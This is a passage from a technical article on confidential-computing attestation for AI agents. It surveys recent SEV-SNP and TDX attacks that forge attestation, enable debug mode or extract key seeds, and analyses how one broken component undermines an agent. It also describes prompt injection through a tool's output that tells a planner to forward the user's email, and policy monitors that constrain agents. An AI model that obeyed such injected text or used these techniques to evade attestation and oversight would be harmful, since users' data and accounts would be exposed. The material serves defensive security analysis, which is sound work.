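The POE format has no way to revoke a single endorsement. An issuer can revoke its signing certificate, but this cancels every endorsement under it. Bronk and colleagues suggest using a separate intermediate certificate for each fleet, tenant or batch to limit the disruption. They also recommend short validity periods and suggest renewing endorsements at each Intel TCB recovery. Intel's five recoveries from February 2024 to February 2026 were about six months apart on average, so renewing at each one would reduce the exposure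 from five years to roughly half a year.

TEE Anchor's revocation list handles an ordinary sale better. The seller can revoke one machine's certificate on the day the machine leaves, and verifiers that download the new list will reject that machine. But checking the list is optional, and an operator who secretly removed a server has no reason to revoke its certificate.

### Genuine evidence and the wrong connection

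An attacker can sometimes leave the evidence intact and interfere with the connection instead. The simplest such attack combines evidence from the attacker's machine with an ownership certificate for someone else's machine. POE and TEE Anchor prevent this because the identifiers differ. Attacks on attested TLS are harder to prevent. TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Attested TLS ties a TLS session to TEE evidence, usually by including session information, such as the server's certificate, in the evidence.

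In 2026, Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues found that this link can fail. In a diversion attack, a connection meant for a legitimate server silently goes to a compromised machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that the researchers tested seven ways of binding evidence to a connection and that none prevented the attack. The affected products included Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast.

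Sakurai explains that two TEEs running the same software have the same measurement, so the client can't tell the intended machine from another machine running it. He distinguishes diversion from a related attack, CVE-2026-33697, in which the attacker opens a session with a genuine server, reuses the session information in a second session with the client, and can then read both sessions.

A chip list helps against diversion because it stops the attacker from sending the connection to a server he has opened himself. Sakurai argues that it also helps against the relay attack, which requires a private key stolen from the TEE if the protocol is well designed. His argument depends on such keys leaking only through physical attacks. If a software bug exposes the planner's TLS key, an impostor can use it even if the planner's processor is on every list.

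*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes TL-SLatch, a design that attests that the server's key material for the current connection originated inside the protected environment and separately checks the service's identity. Both checks matter because valid evidence and a valid TLS identity can belong to different endpoints.

For an agent, even a diversion between two well-guarded machines could do harm. Another customer might run the same published sub-agent software in the same cloud. That customer's instance would pass both the measurement and chip identifier checks, so the planner would send it the user's code. Sakurai's analysis treats every instance with an accepted measurement as equally trustworthy, so the planner would also need a way to identify its own sub-agent.

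### Trust in the operator again

All these mechanisms require customers to trust an operator, which many had bought TEEs to avoid. The complaint predates the interposer attacks. *TEE engineering Part 1*, a 2024 post on Flashbots' forum, acknowledged that attestation by a cloud provider protects better against physical attacks, but objected that it relies on proprietary services that outsiders can't audit. Chuang and colleagues now advise TEE users to make sure they trust their cloud provider.

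Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach reply that customers already had to trust the provider, because the vendors' threat models exclude physical attackers. A location proof makes that trust explicit and identifies a company that the customer can hold responsible. It also narrows that trust. The customer has to rely on the provider to guard the hardware and issue accurate certificates, but doesn't have to trust its administrators or hypervisor with the data.

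This reply holds only to the extent that the TEE keeps the provider's software out, and current clouds fall short of that. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that customers can confirm they are running Google's firmware binary but can't inspect its source code. Google's host also supplies configuration tables containing code that the guest's kernel executes, and Google publishes no signed reference values for them. Researchers have used such tables on other SEV-SNP machines to read and write a guest's private memory. Microsoft has published the source of the software layer beneath its confidential VMs, but customers can't verify that the running binary was built from it. Customers of either company are therefore trusting it with more than physical custody, and an ownership certificate wouldn't change that. DCEA on bare metal would help with the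 hypervisor if outsiders can inspect the software behind the approved measurements.

The remaining trust rests largely on incentives. *Proof of Cloud* assumes that a provider caught attacking its own servers would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. That is plausible for a large cloud company, but less so if a government compels the company to act in secret. The assumption gives almost no assurance about an anonymous operator with a server at home, and a network that admits such operators can't fix this by adding their chips to a list.

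## New breaks from October 2025 to autumn 2026

On 13 October 2025, two weeks before TEE.fail became public, AMD published a bulletin on RMPocalypse, an attack that a malicious host can carry out in software, without an interposer. SEV-SNP is supposed to protect against such a host, so AMD couldn't dismiss the attack as out of scope. Researchers published at least six more software attacks on SEV-SNP in the next thirteen months. AMD answered most of them with a TCB recovery. An attack on EPYC Milan is worse because it defeats the recovery mechanism.

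### RMPocalypse

SEV-SNP uses the Reverse Map Table (RMP) to keep the hypervisor out of a guest's memory. The RMP records the owner and permissions of each 4-kilobyte page. AMD keeps the table in main memory because it covers all the machine's memory, and some of its entries protect the pages that hold the table itself.

This works only once the table contains the right entries. While the Secure Processor fills it in, a temporary barrier blocks the main cores from that part of memory. Schlüter and Shinde (2025), in *RMPocalypse*, found that the hypervisor can get a write past both protections. The barrier stops writes at the memory controller, but the hypervisor can leave a write in the cache until the Secure Processor finishes and lifts the barrier. The hypervisor then flushes the cache, and the write reaches the table. The RMP check doesn't stop it, because the processor makes that check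 before data enter the cache.

The hypervisor needs to overwrite only eight bytes, because one entry controls access to all the others. It can then change the encrypted page that holds a guest's settings and launch digest, the same page that BadRAM reached through a memory alias. Schlüter and Shinde used this to forge attestation and to switch on debug mode, a developer setting that lets the hypervisor read a guest's memory in plain text. The attack succeeded every time and affects all three EPYC generations that support SEV-SNP.

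Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, a server maker's summary of AMD's bulletin, lists firmware updates as the remedy. TCB recovery works here because the attacker never gets the VCEK. A host that stays on old firmware can therefore produce false reports only under the old version's key.

### StackWarp

RMPocalypse corrupts the protections before a guest starts, whereas *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, January 2026) interferes with a guest that is already running.

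A program keeps temporary data and return addresses on a stack, and a register called the stack pointer marks the top of the stack. In AMD processors, a unit called the stack engine helps track this pointer. When two threads share a core, a hypervisor on one thread can corrupt the stack pointer of a guest on the other by changing a setting. The guest may then use the wrong value or return to the wrong place in its own code.

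The hypervisor can do this without reading the guest's memory. According to The Hacker News (2026), the researchers recovered an RSA private key and ran their own code inside a confidential VM. The guest's attestation report remained accurate because the guest had started with the right software. If the agent's planner ran in the attacked guest, the key-release service would receive the correct measurement while the host influenced the planner's actions.

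AMD rated the flaw's severity 4.6 out of 10. It had released microcode fixes in July and October 2025, before publication. Operators can also prevent the attack by turning off hyper-threading. The microcode version is part of the TCB version from which the chip derives the VCEK, so a verifier can require the fix.

AMD had repaired microcode in this way before. EntrySign, a flaw in the signature check on microcode updates, let an administrator load malicious microcode. AMD fixed the check and told customers that a guest could confirm the fix through its attestation report, although some platforms first needed new SEV firmware to support this.

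### Fabricked

An EPYC processor consists of several small chips connected by AMD's Infinity Fabric, which routes some requests to memory and others to devices such as network cards. Because devices differ between motherboards, the motherboard's startup firmware configures part of this routing. SEV-SNP treats the firmware as untrusted because a cloud provider may supply its own, so AMD relies on the Secure Processor to check the configuration.

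Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, in *FABRICKED*, a paper published in April 2026, found two problems with this arrangement:

1. The startup firmware is supposed to have the routing rules locked before the operating system starts. The Secure Processor did not check that they were locked before it set up SEV-SNP.
2. The interconnect has one set of rules for memory and another for devices. Requests for memory from the main cores follow the memory rules, which the startup firmware can't change. But when the Secure Processor sent a request for memory, the interconnect applied the device rules first.

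A malicious host can use these two faults to discard the Secure Processor's writes. While the Secure Processor is filling in the RMP, the host adds a device rule that covers the table's addresses but leads to no device. The interconnect drops the writes without reporting an error. The Secure Processor then treats SEV-SNP as ready, but the table still contains whatever the hypervisor had already written there, including permission to change the table later.

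The researchers forged attestation in every attempt by replaying an honest guest's encrypted launch digest, as in BadRAM, just before a different guest asked for its report. The Secure Processor accepted the copy because it encrypts these digests under a key that changes only when the host restarts.

Turning on debug mode took some luck. The debug setting is a single bit in an encrypted block of 16 bytes, and the attacker can't choose what that block will decrypt to. He can replace the ciphertext with something else, which decrypts to effectively random data, so the debug bit has a one-in-two chance of being on. The chance of success within $n$ attempts is

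$$1 - 2^{-n}$$

which is already 99.9% after ten attempts. In 1,006 runs, the researchers needed 1.97 attempts on average, and the whole attack took about 1.6 milliseconds. Their longest run took 21 attempts. The guest can't detect the failures.

The attestation report shows whether debug mode is on, so the attacker waits until the customer has checked the report before turning it on. Asking for another report later may not help much, because the guest's request passes through the hypervisor, which could restore the original block before forwarding it.

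AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 5.9 out of 10 and describes it as a risk to the guest's integrity. The score doesn't count any loss of confidentiality, even though debug mode lets the hypervisor read everything in the guest's memory. Schlüter and colleagues could test only a Zen 5 processor, but AMD also issued fixes for the two earlier generations:

| Processors | Date of the fix | What a verifier can require |
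|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 (Milan, Zen 3) | 2 December 2025 | SNP firmware version 29 or later, and mitigation bit 4 |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 (Zen 4) | 15 December 2025 | SNP firmware version 28 or later |
| EPYC 9005 (Zen 5) | 26 November 2025 | SNP firmware version 5 or later |

In the agent example, the key-release service would need the last rule for the planner and the first for the sub-agent. With those rules, a host can't use Fabricked to get a false report accepted, so TCB recovery restores trust in new evidence.

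The fix was slow to help customers, however. The researchers told AMD about the flaw on 3 August 2025, and AMD acknowledged it on 14 August. Server makers had the fixes by mid-December, but AMD didn't publish its bulletin until 14 April 2026. For those four months, an ordinary verifier had no public reason to reject the older firmware.

Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud providers have to hear about a flaw before their customers do, because the providers install the patches, but in confidential computing the provider may also be the attacker. The researchers told only AMD, but a dishonest provider that received the new firmware could still have compared it with the old version to look for the flaw. A customer who raised the minimum version in April couldn't find out whether anyone had read her data before then.

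The researchers proposed that the Secure Processor check or set the lock itself, and then make a new map of memory to catch overlapping rules. They couldn't tell whether the second problem, the order in which the interconnect applies its rules, was a hardware bug that only a new processor could fix.

### BreakFAST

*BreakFAST*, published by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde on 12 May 2026, also depended on the order of the routing rules. The attack sent the Secure Processor's memory requests to control registers inside the processor. Those registers normally reject the hypervisor's attempts to change sensitive settings, but they accepted these requests because the Secure Processor attaches its own high privileges even to ordinary memory accesses.

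This gave the hypervisor control over the platform's configuration. The researchers turned off the protection that prevents devices from accessing a guest's memory, then forged attestation and enabled debug mode. Both attacks worked every time on Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors. AMD accepted that BreakFAST was within its threat model and recommended updated platform firmware in that month's bulletin (AMD, 2026).

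The ETH Zurich group calls these interconnect corruption attacks (XCA). A firmware update can fix each one, but a verifier has to raise its minimum accepted firmware version each time, and nobody knows how many more of these attacks there are.

### A Milan chip can't recover from a stolen seed

All the repairs to SEV-SNP depend on the VCEK derivation, which gives an attacker running old firmware only an old key. Shen and Qin bypassed this restriction on Milan processors with two attacks, MilanLaunchy and BadFuse.

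MilanLaunchy runs the attacker's code on the Secure Processor, which normally accepts only firmware that AMD has signed. AMD also encrypted some early Milan firmware, and the signature covers the encrypted file, not the decrypted instructions. An attacker can therefore keep a validly signed file but change the decryption key stored with it. The chip does authenticate that key, but with a secret shared by every Milan processor.

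A wrong key would usually turn the firmware into nonsense. But an attacker can find one that produces a chosen first instruction by trying about $2^{32}$ (4.3 billion) keys, which takes a few minutes on average. One instruction is enough if it makes the processor jump to code that the attacker has placed elsewhere.

AMD disclosed the underlying flaw in 2021. It stopped distributing encrypted firmware and raised the version number of the bootloader, the program that loads the rest of the Secure Processor's firmware. The flawed check is in permanent code inside the chip, so AMD couldn't remove it. A host can always reinstall the old bootloader and use MilanLaunchy, but the chip then gives it only the VCEK for that old version. Up to this point, TCB recovery worked as AMD had designed it.

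BadFuse gets the 256-bit root seed from which the chip derives the keys for all versions. The seed is stored in fuses. After startup, the hardware prevents the bootloader from reading these fuses, but Shen and Qin found that the bootloader could still write to them. Writing turns a 0 into a permanent 1 and has no effect on an existing 1.

Suppose the first three bits of the seed are 1, 0 and 1. The attacker writes a 1 to the first bit, restarts the machine and sees that the VCEK is the same, so the bit was already 1. He does the same with the second bit and the VCEK changes, so that bit was 0. Writing a 1 to the third bit leaves the new VCEK unchanged, so that bit was already 1. He can recover the whole seed this way without reading it. This damages the seed on the chip, but the attacker has a record of the original.

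AMD designed an error check for the seed that would have interfered with this method, but the check was switched off on the chips Shen and Qin tested.

The second method doesn't alter the seed. The attacker writes the fingerprint of his own public key to another set of fuses, which makes the chip accept firmware that he has signed. He gives this firmware the highest possible version number. In the simplified formula from earlier, the exponent is then zero:

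$$k_N = H^{0}(s) = s$$

The chip hands the root seed to the attacker's firmware as though it were an ordinary version key.

#### What a verifier can still do

Someone with the seed can sign a report on an ordinary computer, claim it comes from version 29 with the Fabricked fix, and set all the bits that are supposed to show repairs. The signature passes because AMD certifies the matching public key for that version. Requiring a minimum version does not protect a verifier, because the seed also yields the keys for firmware that AMD has not yet released.

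AMD replied to the BadFuse report on 29 April 2026. According to Shen and Qin's appendix, an AMD expert saw no need for action because BadFuse first required MilanLaunchy, which used a flaw AMD had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May, calls MilanLaunchy a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and says it isn't possible on modern firmware. The bulletin doesn't mention BadFuse.

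This reply doesn't address the main problem, which is that an attacker who controls the host can install the old firmware instead of the modern firmware that resists MilanLaunchy. The 2021 mitigation worked because the old firmware yielded only an old key, and BadFuse removes that limit.

MilanLaunchy doesn't work on Zen 4 or Zen 5, because those chips also check a hash of the decrypted firmware. Shen and Qin demonstrated BadFuse only on Milan, so it isn't known whether Zen 4 and Zen 5 protect the seed's fuses against writing. That would matter if someone found another way to run code on the newer chips' Secure Processors.

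Shen had reported issues that might allow this on all three generations. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), bulletin AMD-SB-3033 of 11 August, says the attack needs physical access and falls outside the threat model. AMD mitigated it anyway, as it had with BadRAM. A verifier can check for the fix using a platform-information bit named in the bulletin. On Milan, the update didn't change the bootloader's version number, so checking that number alone wouldn't be enough. AMD had released the server updates in November and December 2025, months before it received the BadFuse report, so they shouldn't be taken as a fix for BadFuse.

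A list of accepted chips still keeps out reports forged with the seed of an unlisted Milan chip. But stealing a seed requires only control of the host and a way to rewrite its firmware. An administrator can often rewrite the firmware remotely through the server's management controller, so guards at the data centre wouldn't stop an intruder from taking the seed of a listed chip. Researchers had previously extracted seeds from Zen 1 to Zen 3 processors by disturbing their supply voltage, but that required opening the machine.

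Switching to a VLEK, the cloud provider's alternative signing key, probably doesn't solve the problem either. Shen and Qin explain that the provider delivers the VLEK to each machine over a channel secured by the VCEK. An attacker with the seed may therefore be able to get the VLEK too.

Revocation helps only after somebody finds out which chip is compromised. Shen and Qin recommend changes that could protect future chips, such as write protection for the fuses and a mandatory error check on the seed. Even if AMD found a way to apply these changes to existing chips, a verifier couldn't tell whether an attacker had extracted the seed before the fix.

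A customer who doesn't trust the host's administrators therefore has to reject Milan altogether. A verifier can do this by removing AMD's Milan root certificate from its store. In the agent example, the sub-agent would have to move to a newer processor before the key-release service gave it any more passwords. A verifier could instead accept listed Milan chips whose administrators it trusts, but the TEE would then no longer protect the customer from the administrators it was meant to exclude.

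### DDRop makes memory writes disappear

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer board that stops selected writes from reaching DDR5 memory. The parts cost $159 per set in a batch of ten, excluding labour and development.

DDR5 changed how processors send commands to memory, which made Battering RAM's address redirection impractical. DDRop uses the memory bus's error handling instead. It makes the memory module treat a write as faulty and discard it, then hides the module's warning from the processor. DDRop's interposer board runs at the memory's normal speed, while earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. An attacker can install the board in minutes and carry out the rest of the attack in software.

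#### Why the old data decrypt correctly

If DDRop drops a write, the old ciphertext stays at its address. Server memory encryption has no counter, so the next read gives the processor the old plaintext without any error.

Intel's cryptographic-integrity mode doesn't detect dropped writes either, because the old data and their authentication code both stay in place and still match. DDRop therefore doesn't have to record or replay anything.

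The researchers used this against the tables that map a TDX virtual machine's memory to physical addresses. TDX encrypts these tables so that the hypervisor can't tamper with them. When the host adds a new page to the tables, Intel's TDX module first fills it with empty entries. The attack has three parts:

1. The attacker arranges for the page to contain old ciphertext that will decrypt to mappings of his choice.
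2. He asks the TDX module to add the page, and DDRop drops the writes that would have emptied it.
3. The processor reads the old ciphertext as valid mappings, which give the attacker's own virtual machine access to any physical address.

This works every time. What the attacker can do with that access depends on the integrity mode:

| Result on TDX | Default mode (logical integrity) | Cryptographic integrity |
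|---|---|---|
| Debug mode on another customer's virtual machine | Yes | No |
| False measurement for the attacker's own virtual machine | Yes | Yes |

For the first result, the attacker corrupts the victim's encrypted settings until the debug bit is on. Each attempt has a 50% chance of success, as in Fabricked. The hypervisor then reads the victim's memory and restores the original settings, so the victim's attestation status doesn't change. The cryptographic mode prevents this because the attacker's and victim's virtual machines use different keys, and the processor detects writes made under the wrong key.

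For the second result, the attacker starts his own backdoored virtual machine. Its settings are encrypted under its own key, so he can write plain text to them and replace the launch measurement with that of trusted software. The TDX module then includes the false measurement in a valid attestation report. Because the attack involves only one key, the stronger mode doesn't prevent it.

This attack forges measurements on TDX without a stolen PCK. The quote contains the machine's real identifier, so a list of approved chips doesn't help if that machine is on it. In the agent example, the operator of the model server could start a backdoored version of the server, present the published measurement and receive the user's keys.

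#### The effect on AMD and the vendors' replies

DDRop also works against SEV-SNP, but SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes its effect there as more limited. The researchers demonstrated the debug mode and forged evidence attacks on TDX. On SEV-SNP, an attacker can make a guest continue with old data. For example, if the planner removed a permission from its memory and DDRop dropped that write, the planner might later act as though it still had the permission.

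Intel and AMD acknowledged the findings but said that attacks requiring physical access were outside their threat models. SC Media reports that a simple software patch isn't feasible. TCB recovery can't restore trust here, because every firmware version uses the same memory encryption, which doesn't guarantee freshness. De Meulemeester and colleagues released the board's design and firmware as open source, so an attacker wouldn't have to repeat the research.

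### Mior and SKYFALL

Two more software attacks on SEV-SNP became public in the week of 13 November 2026. XCA's *Mior* (2026) exploits the same routing problem as Fabricked. Fabricked discards the Secure Processor's writes, while Mior redirects the processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls, which can return the responses the processor expects. The startup checks then pass even though the real RMP is uninitialised. The hypervisor can then read and change a guest's memory and forge attestation reports.

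*SKYFALL* reads data from a processor's cache. To save time, AMD processors use a short hash of an address to predict where in the cache the data will be. Different addresses can have the same hash, so an attacker can choose one with the same hash as the address of secret data, and the processor may briefly use the secret before it detects the mistake. Earlier attacks exploited such collisions between ordinary program addresses. SKYFALL found that collisions also occur with the physical addresses that the processor uses internally, and that AMD's existing mitigations had gaps. The attack leaks the state of SEV-SNP guests, but doesn't forge attestation evidence.

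AMD's fixes for both attacks, SEV firmware for Mior and microcode for SKYFALL, are dated 12 August, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*. But AMD planned to give server makers the complete platform firmware only in November for SKYFALL and in December for Mior, after the details were public. A verifier that required the fixes immediately could reject honest operators who were waiting for a BIOS update, while one that waited would accept machines with a published weakness.

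### The attacks compared

In this table, an attack counts as repairable if an update stops it and a verifier can require that update. Secrets that leaked before the update remain exposed. "Software" means the attacker controls the host and needs no physical access.

| Attack | Access needed | Kind of failure | Repairable by update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | Software | Key theft and workload secret theft on SGX | Yes |
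| SGAxe (2020) | Software | Key theft on SGX | Yes |
| ÆPIC Leak (2022) | Software | Workload secret theft on SGX | Yes |
| BadRAM (2024) | Brief access to a memory module; software in some cases | Measurement forgery on SEV-SNP | Yes |
| EntrySign (2025) | Software | Malicious microcode, which can undermine SEV-SNP's protections | Yes |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 interposer | Access to SGX memory; measurement forgery on SEV-SNP | No |
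| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 interposer | Key theft on SGX | No |
| RMPocalypse (2025) | Software | Measurement forgery and workload secret theft on SEV-SNP | Yes |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 interposer | Key theft on SGX and TDX; workload secret theft on SEV-SNP | No |
| StackWarp (2026) | Software | Workload secret theft and control of a running SEV-SNP guest | Yes |
| Fabricked (2026) | Software, including startup firmware | Measurement forgery and workload secret theft on SEV-SNP | Yes |
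| BreakFAST (2026) | Software | Measurement forgery and workload secret theft on SEV-SNP | Yes |
| MilanLaunchy with BadFuse (2026) | Software, including startup firmware | Key theft for every firmware version on EPYC Milan | No |
| AMD-SB-3033 (2026) | Physical access | Possible code execution on AMD's Secure Processor | Yes |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 interposer | Measurement forgery and workload secret theft on TDX; stale memory on SEV-SNP | No |
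| Mior (2026) | Software, including startup firmware | Measurement forgery and workload secret theft on SEV-SNP | Yes, with platform firmware due in December 2026 |
| SKYFALL (2026) | Software | Workload secret theft on SEV-SNP | Yes, with platform firmware due in November 2026 |

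## What a broken component does to a claim about a whole agent

The user in the agent example wants to know that every component runs the published code on genuine hardware, that no operator can read or alter her data, and that nobody else can use her passwords. A failure in any of the four components makes this composite claim false as a whole.

After a failure, the user will want to know what she can still believe. For example, if someone has forged evidence for the component that runs test code, she will want to know whether they have also read her email. The answer depends on which component failed, how it failed and what the other components gave it.

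### When the weakest link decides

One broken component undermines any claim about the agent that depends on all its components, but a narrower claim may depend on only some of them. For example, if a sub-agent runs code but has no access to the user's mailbox, forged attestation evidence for that sub-agent doesn't directly expose the user's email.

A claim can also have two protections, either of which is enough. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes a system whose privacy claims hold as long as either the hardware maker's guarantees hold or nobody has compromised the rest of the platform, including its operators. An attacker therefore needs both a flaw in the TEE and a compromised operator. Suppose, for illustration, that the hardware fails with probability 2% and the operator is dishonest with probability 5%. If the two are independent, the data leak with probability 0.1%.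 The combination protects less against interposers, because the weakness in the memory encryption is permanent and known. The probability of hardware failure is then 100%, so the probability of a leak rises to 5%, the chance that the operator is dishonest.

An agent can be weaker than its weakest component. Even if all the agent's own machines are sound, an attacker with a PCK from a second-hand server can insert a fake model server into the agent.

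### Breaking the example agent one part at a time

Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, distinguish nine security goals. Most of what the user cares about fits into four claims:

- **Code identity:** each component runs the published code on genuine hardware.
- **Secrecy of prompts:** nobody outside the components can read what they send to the model and to each other.
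- **Integrity of outputs:** the results are what the published code computes from the user's data.
- **Authorship of actions:** whatever happens under the user's accounts is the work of this agent.

Suppose a thief has extracted a PCK from a server that the planner and the key-release service would accept as the model server. He forges a TDX quote, relays a GPU report as in the dstack attack and gets the planner to connect to his own machine. He can then read every prompt, including any email and source code in it, and choose every answer. The genuine planner still carries out the actions, but it follows plans the thief wrote.

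The same PCK can certify SGX evidence. If the user would also accept evidence from that chip for the key-release service, the thief can run a fake service and ask her for her passwords. The attack fails if she has already checked the real service and keeps using the public key from its evidence.

Someone who extracts the root seed from the sub-agent's Milan processor can forge reports for any firmware version, but only under that chip's identity. Shen and Qin have published source code for the complete attack. An impostor sub-agent sees the code that the planner sends it, can report that failing tests have passed and can misuse any repository password it receives, but it doesn't see the other prompts.

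An attacker who forges an attestation report using a broken Milan chip can choose which measurement to put in it. If the key-release service also accepts Milan chips for the planner, the attacker can pose as the planner and request all the agent's keys. Whether a broken Milan chip compromises one component or the whole agent therefore depends on which chips the verifier's policy accepts for the planner. AMD has a separate root certificate for each product, so the policy can require the planner's evidence to come from a Zen 5 chip.

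If an attacker reads the passwords out of the key-release service's memory, every component still runs the right code and passes attestation. But the attacker can now log in to the mailbox and the repository without the agent. He can also edit the messages and files that the agent reads, so the agent computes correctly from false data. If the service's keys also decrypt stored conversations, he can read those.

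The planner's operator could use Fabricked to forge the planner's measurement if the firmware is old and the verifier doesn't require the fix. A backdoored planner receives all the prompts and the passwords, and decides on the actions. The chip is genuine and can be on every list of approved chips.

| Break | Code identity | Secrecy of prompts | Integrity of outputs | Authorship of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
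| Stolen PCK used for a fake model server | Lost for the model server | Lost | Lost | Weakened: the genuine planner acts on the thief's plans |
| Milan seed used for a fake sub-agent | Lost for the sub-agent | Lost only for what the sub-agent receives | Lost for its results and whatever uses them | Lost for accounts whose passwords it receives |
| Passwords read from the key-release service | Survives | Survives, unless its keys decrypt stored prompts | Computation survives, but the thief can alter the input | Lost for every account |
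| Planner's measurement forged | Lost for the planner | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Code identity and authorship can fail separately. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present valid identity credentials while running a compromised model in a manipulated environment. The theft from the key-release service is the opposite case, where the software is intact but someone else has its credentials.

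A signed record of actions could help separate the agent's work from that of someone using a stolen password. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) proposes that each entry reference a fresh attestation result, so that a reviewer can trace an output to an attested platform and an authorisation without relying on the operator's word. A login with the stolen password would have no matching entry. But the proposal works only while the attestation is sound. An operator who has forged the planner's measurement can produce complete records for a backdoored planner, each with a valid attestation result.

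### Damage follows secrets and authority

Four rules produce the entries in the table, and they apply to other agents too:

1. Anything that flows into a broken component may leak.
2. Anything that flows out of it may be false, and so may anything computed from that.
3. An attacker can use any credential that the component holds, or that others would release on seeing its evidence.
4. If others rely on the component's verdicts, every component that it approved is in doubt.

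An analyst can estimate the damage by applying the rules repeatedly until no new effects appear. If the planner asks a currency converter for one exchange rate and the converter's TEE fails, an attacker learns one query and can falsify one number. A failure in the key-release service exposes two entire accounts, including years of email unrelated to the task.

In an AI agent, however, the second rule can reach further than in ordinary software. Forough and colleagues explain that data can manipulate an agent's decisions, because a language model reads its instructions and data as the same kind of text. A fake converter could return a number followed by an instruction for the planner to forward the user's email. Such attacks don't require a broken TEE. In 2025, researchers used an exploit called EchoLeak to show that one malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak sensitive data without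 any action by the user.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used interface between agents and tools, adds to the problem by putting the output of all connected tools into the model's context without recording which tool produced what. According to a security analysis of 847 attack scenarios, cited by Forough and colleagues, MCP raised the success rate of injected instructions by 23% to 41% compared with other ways of connecting tools. The damage from a broken tool is therefore limited only if something outside the model restricts which actions the tool's output can trigger.

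*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system built on SEV-SNP and NVIDIA GPUs that limits what an agent can do by checking every tool call and message against a policy. The check runs outside the part of the virtual machine where the agent runs. If the policy barred the planner from forwarding mail to new addresses, the fake converter's sentence would have no effect. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) takes a related approach for agents on supercomputers, by attesting whether an agent's observed actions fit its authorised job. Both methods can catch a compromised component whose actions break the policy or don't fit the job, but not an attacker who only reads data.

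#### A broken verifier

The fourth rule describes the most damaging failure. Suppose the agent's components rely on a shared verifier, running in its own TEE, to check each other's evidence and sign the results. Anyone who steals the verifier's signing key can approve an impostor running on any vendor's hardware, or outside a TEE entirely, without an Intel PCK or an AMD VCEK. Revoking an Intel or AMD certificate would not help, because the stolen key belongs to the verifier's operator.

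A software bug can have a similar effect. Existing verifiers load a separate plugin for each type of TEE, and Sadri Sinaki and colleagues warn that a bug in any plugin compromises verification for every platform. A flaw in the code that parses SGX quotes could lead the verifier to approve a fake AMD planner. Their system, TrustMee, runs each platform's checking code in a sandbox, which should confine the damage to that platform.

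Even without a shared verifier, the user depends on checks she didn't make herself. She checks the key-release service, which checks the planner. To trust the planner through the service, she needs what Forough and colleagues call attestation transitivity, which they say no current TEE architecture supports natively. Whether she can rely on the service's check depends on exactly what it checked and whether she authorized it to check on her behalf. If she verified all four components herself, a broken key-release service could still leak her passwords, but it couldn't make her accept a fake planner.

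Forough and colleagues conclude that designers should draw the trust boundary around the components that hold secrets and authority. In the example, the planner, the key-release service and any shared verifier should have the best-protected hardware and the strictest acceptance rules. A tool that receives only one query can have less protected hardware and looser rules.

### The odds that something is broken

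Nobody has good figures for how often TEEs fail in practice, so the probabilities below are invented to show how the arithmetic works. Count the GPU as a fifth component, and suppose that each is sound with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The probability that all five are sound is

$$0.98^5 \approx 0.90$$

A 2% risk for each component has become a 10% risk for the composite claim.

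The components of a real agent don't fail independently. The model server and the key-release service both depend on Intel's root, for instance. In the extreme case, a single common cause would break either all five components or none:

| | All five sound | All five broken |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | About 90% | About 3 in a billion |
| One common cause | 98% | 2% |

A claim that depends on every component is more likely to hold if the components share a vendor, because fewer separate things can go wrong. But when something does go wrong, no component can still be trusted. Adding vendors to a simple chain makes a failure somewhere more likely, and helps only if the design can tolerate that failure.

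Omega places many agents in one confidential VM so that more of them fit on each server. Bodea and colleagues chose this design because separate confidential VMs use a lot of memory and SEV-SNP allows only about 500 per machine. Each VM also took about 18 seconds to start. When the agents share one processor and one GPU, the illustrative probability that everything is sound rises to 96%. But a successful attack on that processor could expose all the agents on it, along with the monitor and policy checks that supervise them.

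#### The number of chips a verifier accepts

These calculations cover only the agent's own hardware. A stolen attestation key can come from any chip in the verifier's acceptance set. If the set has $N$ chips and the chance that someone has stolen a given chip's key is $p$, the chance of at least one stolen key is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If $p$ is one in a million, the result is about 63% when the verifier accepts a million chips and about 0.02% when it accepts only 200 listed chips.

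The comparison assumes that keys are stolen at random. If the acceptance set is open, a competent attacker can buy a server, take it apart and almost certainly steal its key. With a list, he has to reach particular machines, and he may try harder to reach them because they are listed. If $p$ for a listed chip were one in 10,000, the risk for a list of 200 chips would be about 2%. The list would be as risky as the open set of a million only if $p$ were one in 200.

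A list should also say which chip may perform which role. Otherwise the thief with a listed sub-agent's key could pose as the planner.

### Two vendors for one job

Suppose the planner sends each request to two model servers, one on Intel hardware and one on AMD, and acts only if their answers agree. If each is broken with probability 2%, independently, an attacker can falsify an answer only with probability

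$$0.02^2 = 0.0004$$

or 0.04%. But both servers see the prompt, so it leaks if either is broken:

$$1-0.98^2 \approx 0.04$$

The second server makes integrity 50 times safer and roughly doubles the risk to secrecy.

Using two vendors' trusted execution environments provides redundancy only if the verifier requires evidence from both. If it accepts either vendor's evidence for the same role, an attacker can choose whichever is easier to forge. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for AI agents, describes a system called CrossGuard that lets TDX and SEV-SNP environments attest to each other without a shared trust infrastructure. This is useful when an agent's parts run on different clouds, but it doesn't provide redundancy.

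#### Do different vendors fail independently?

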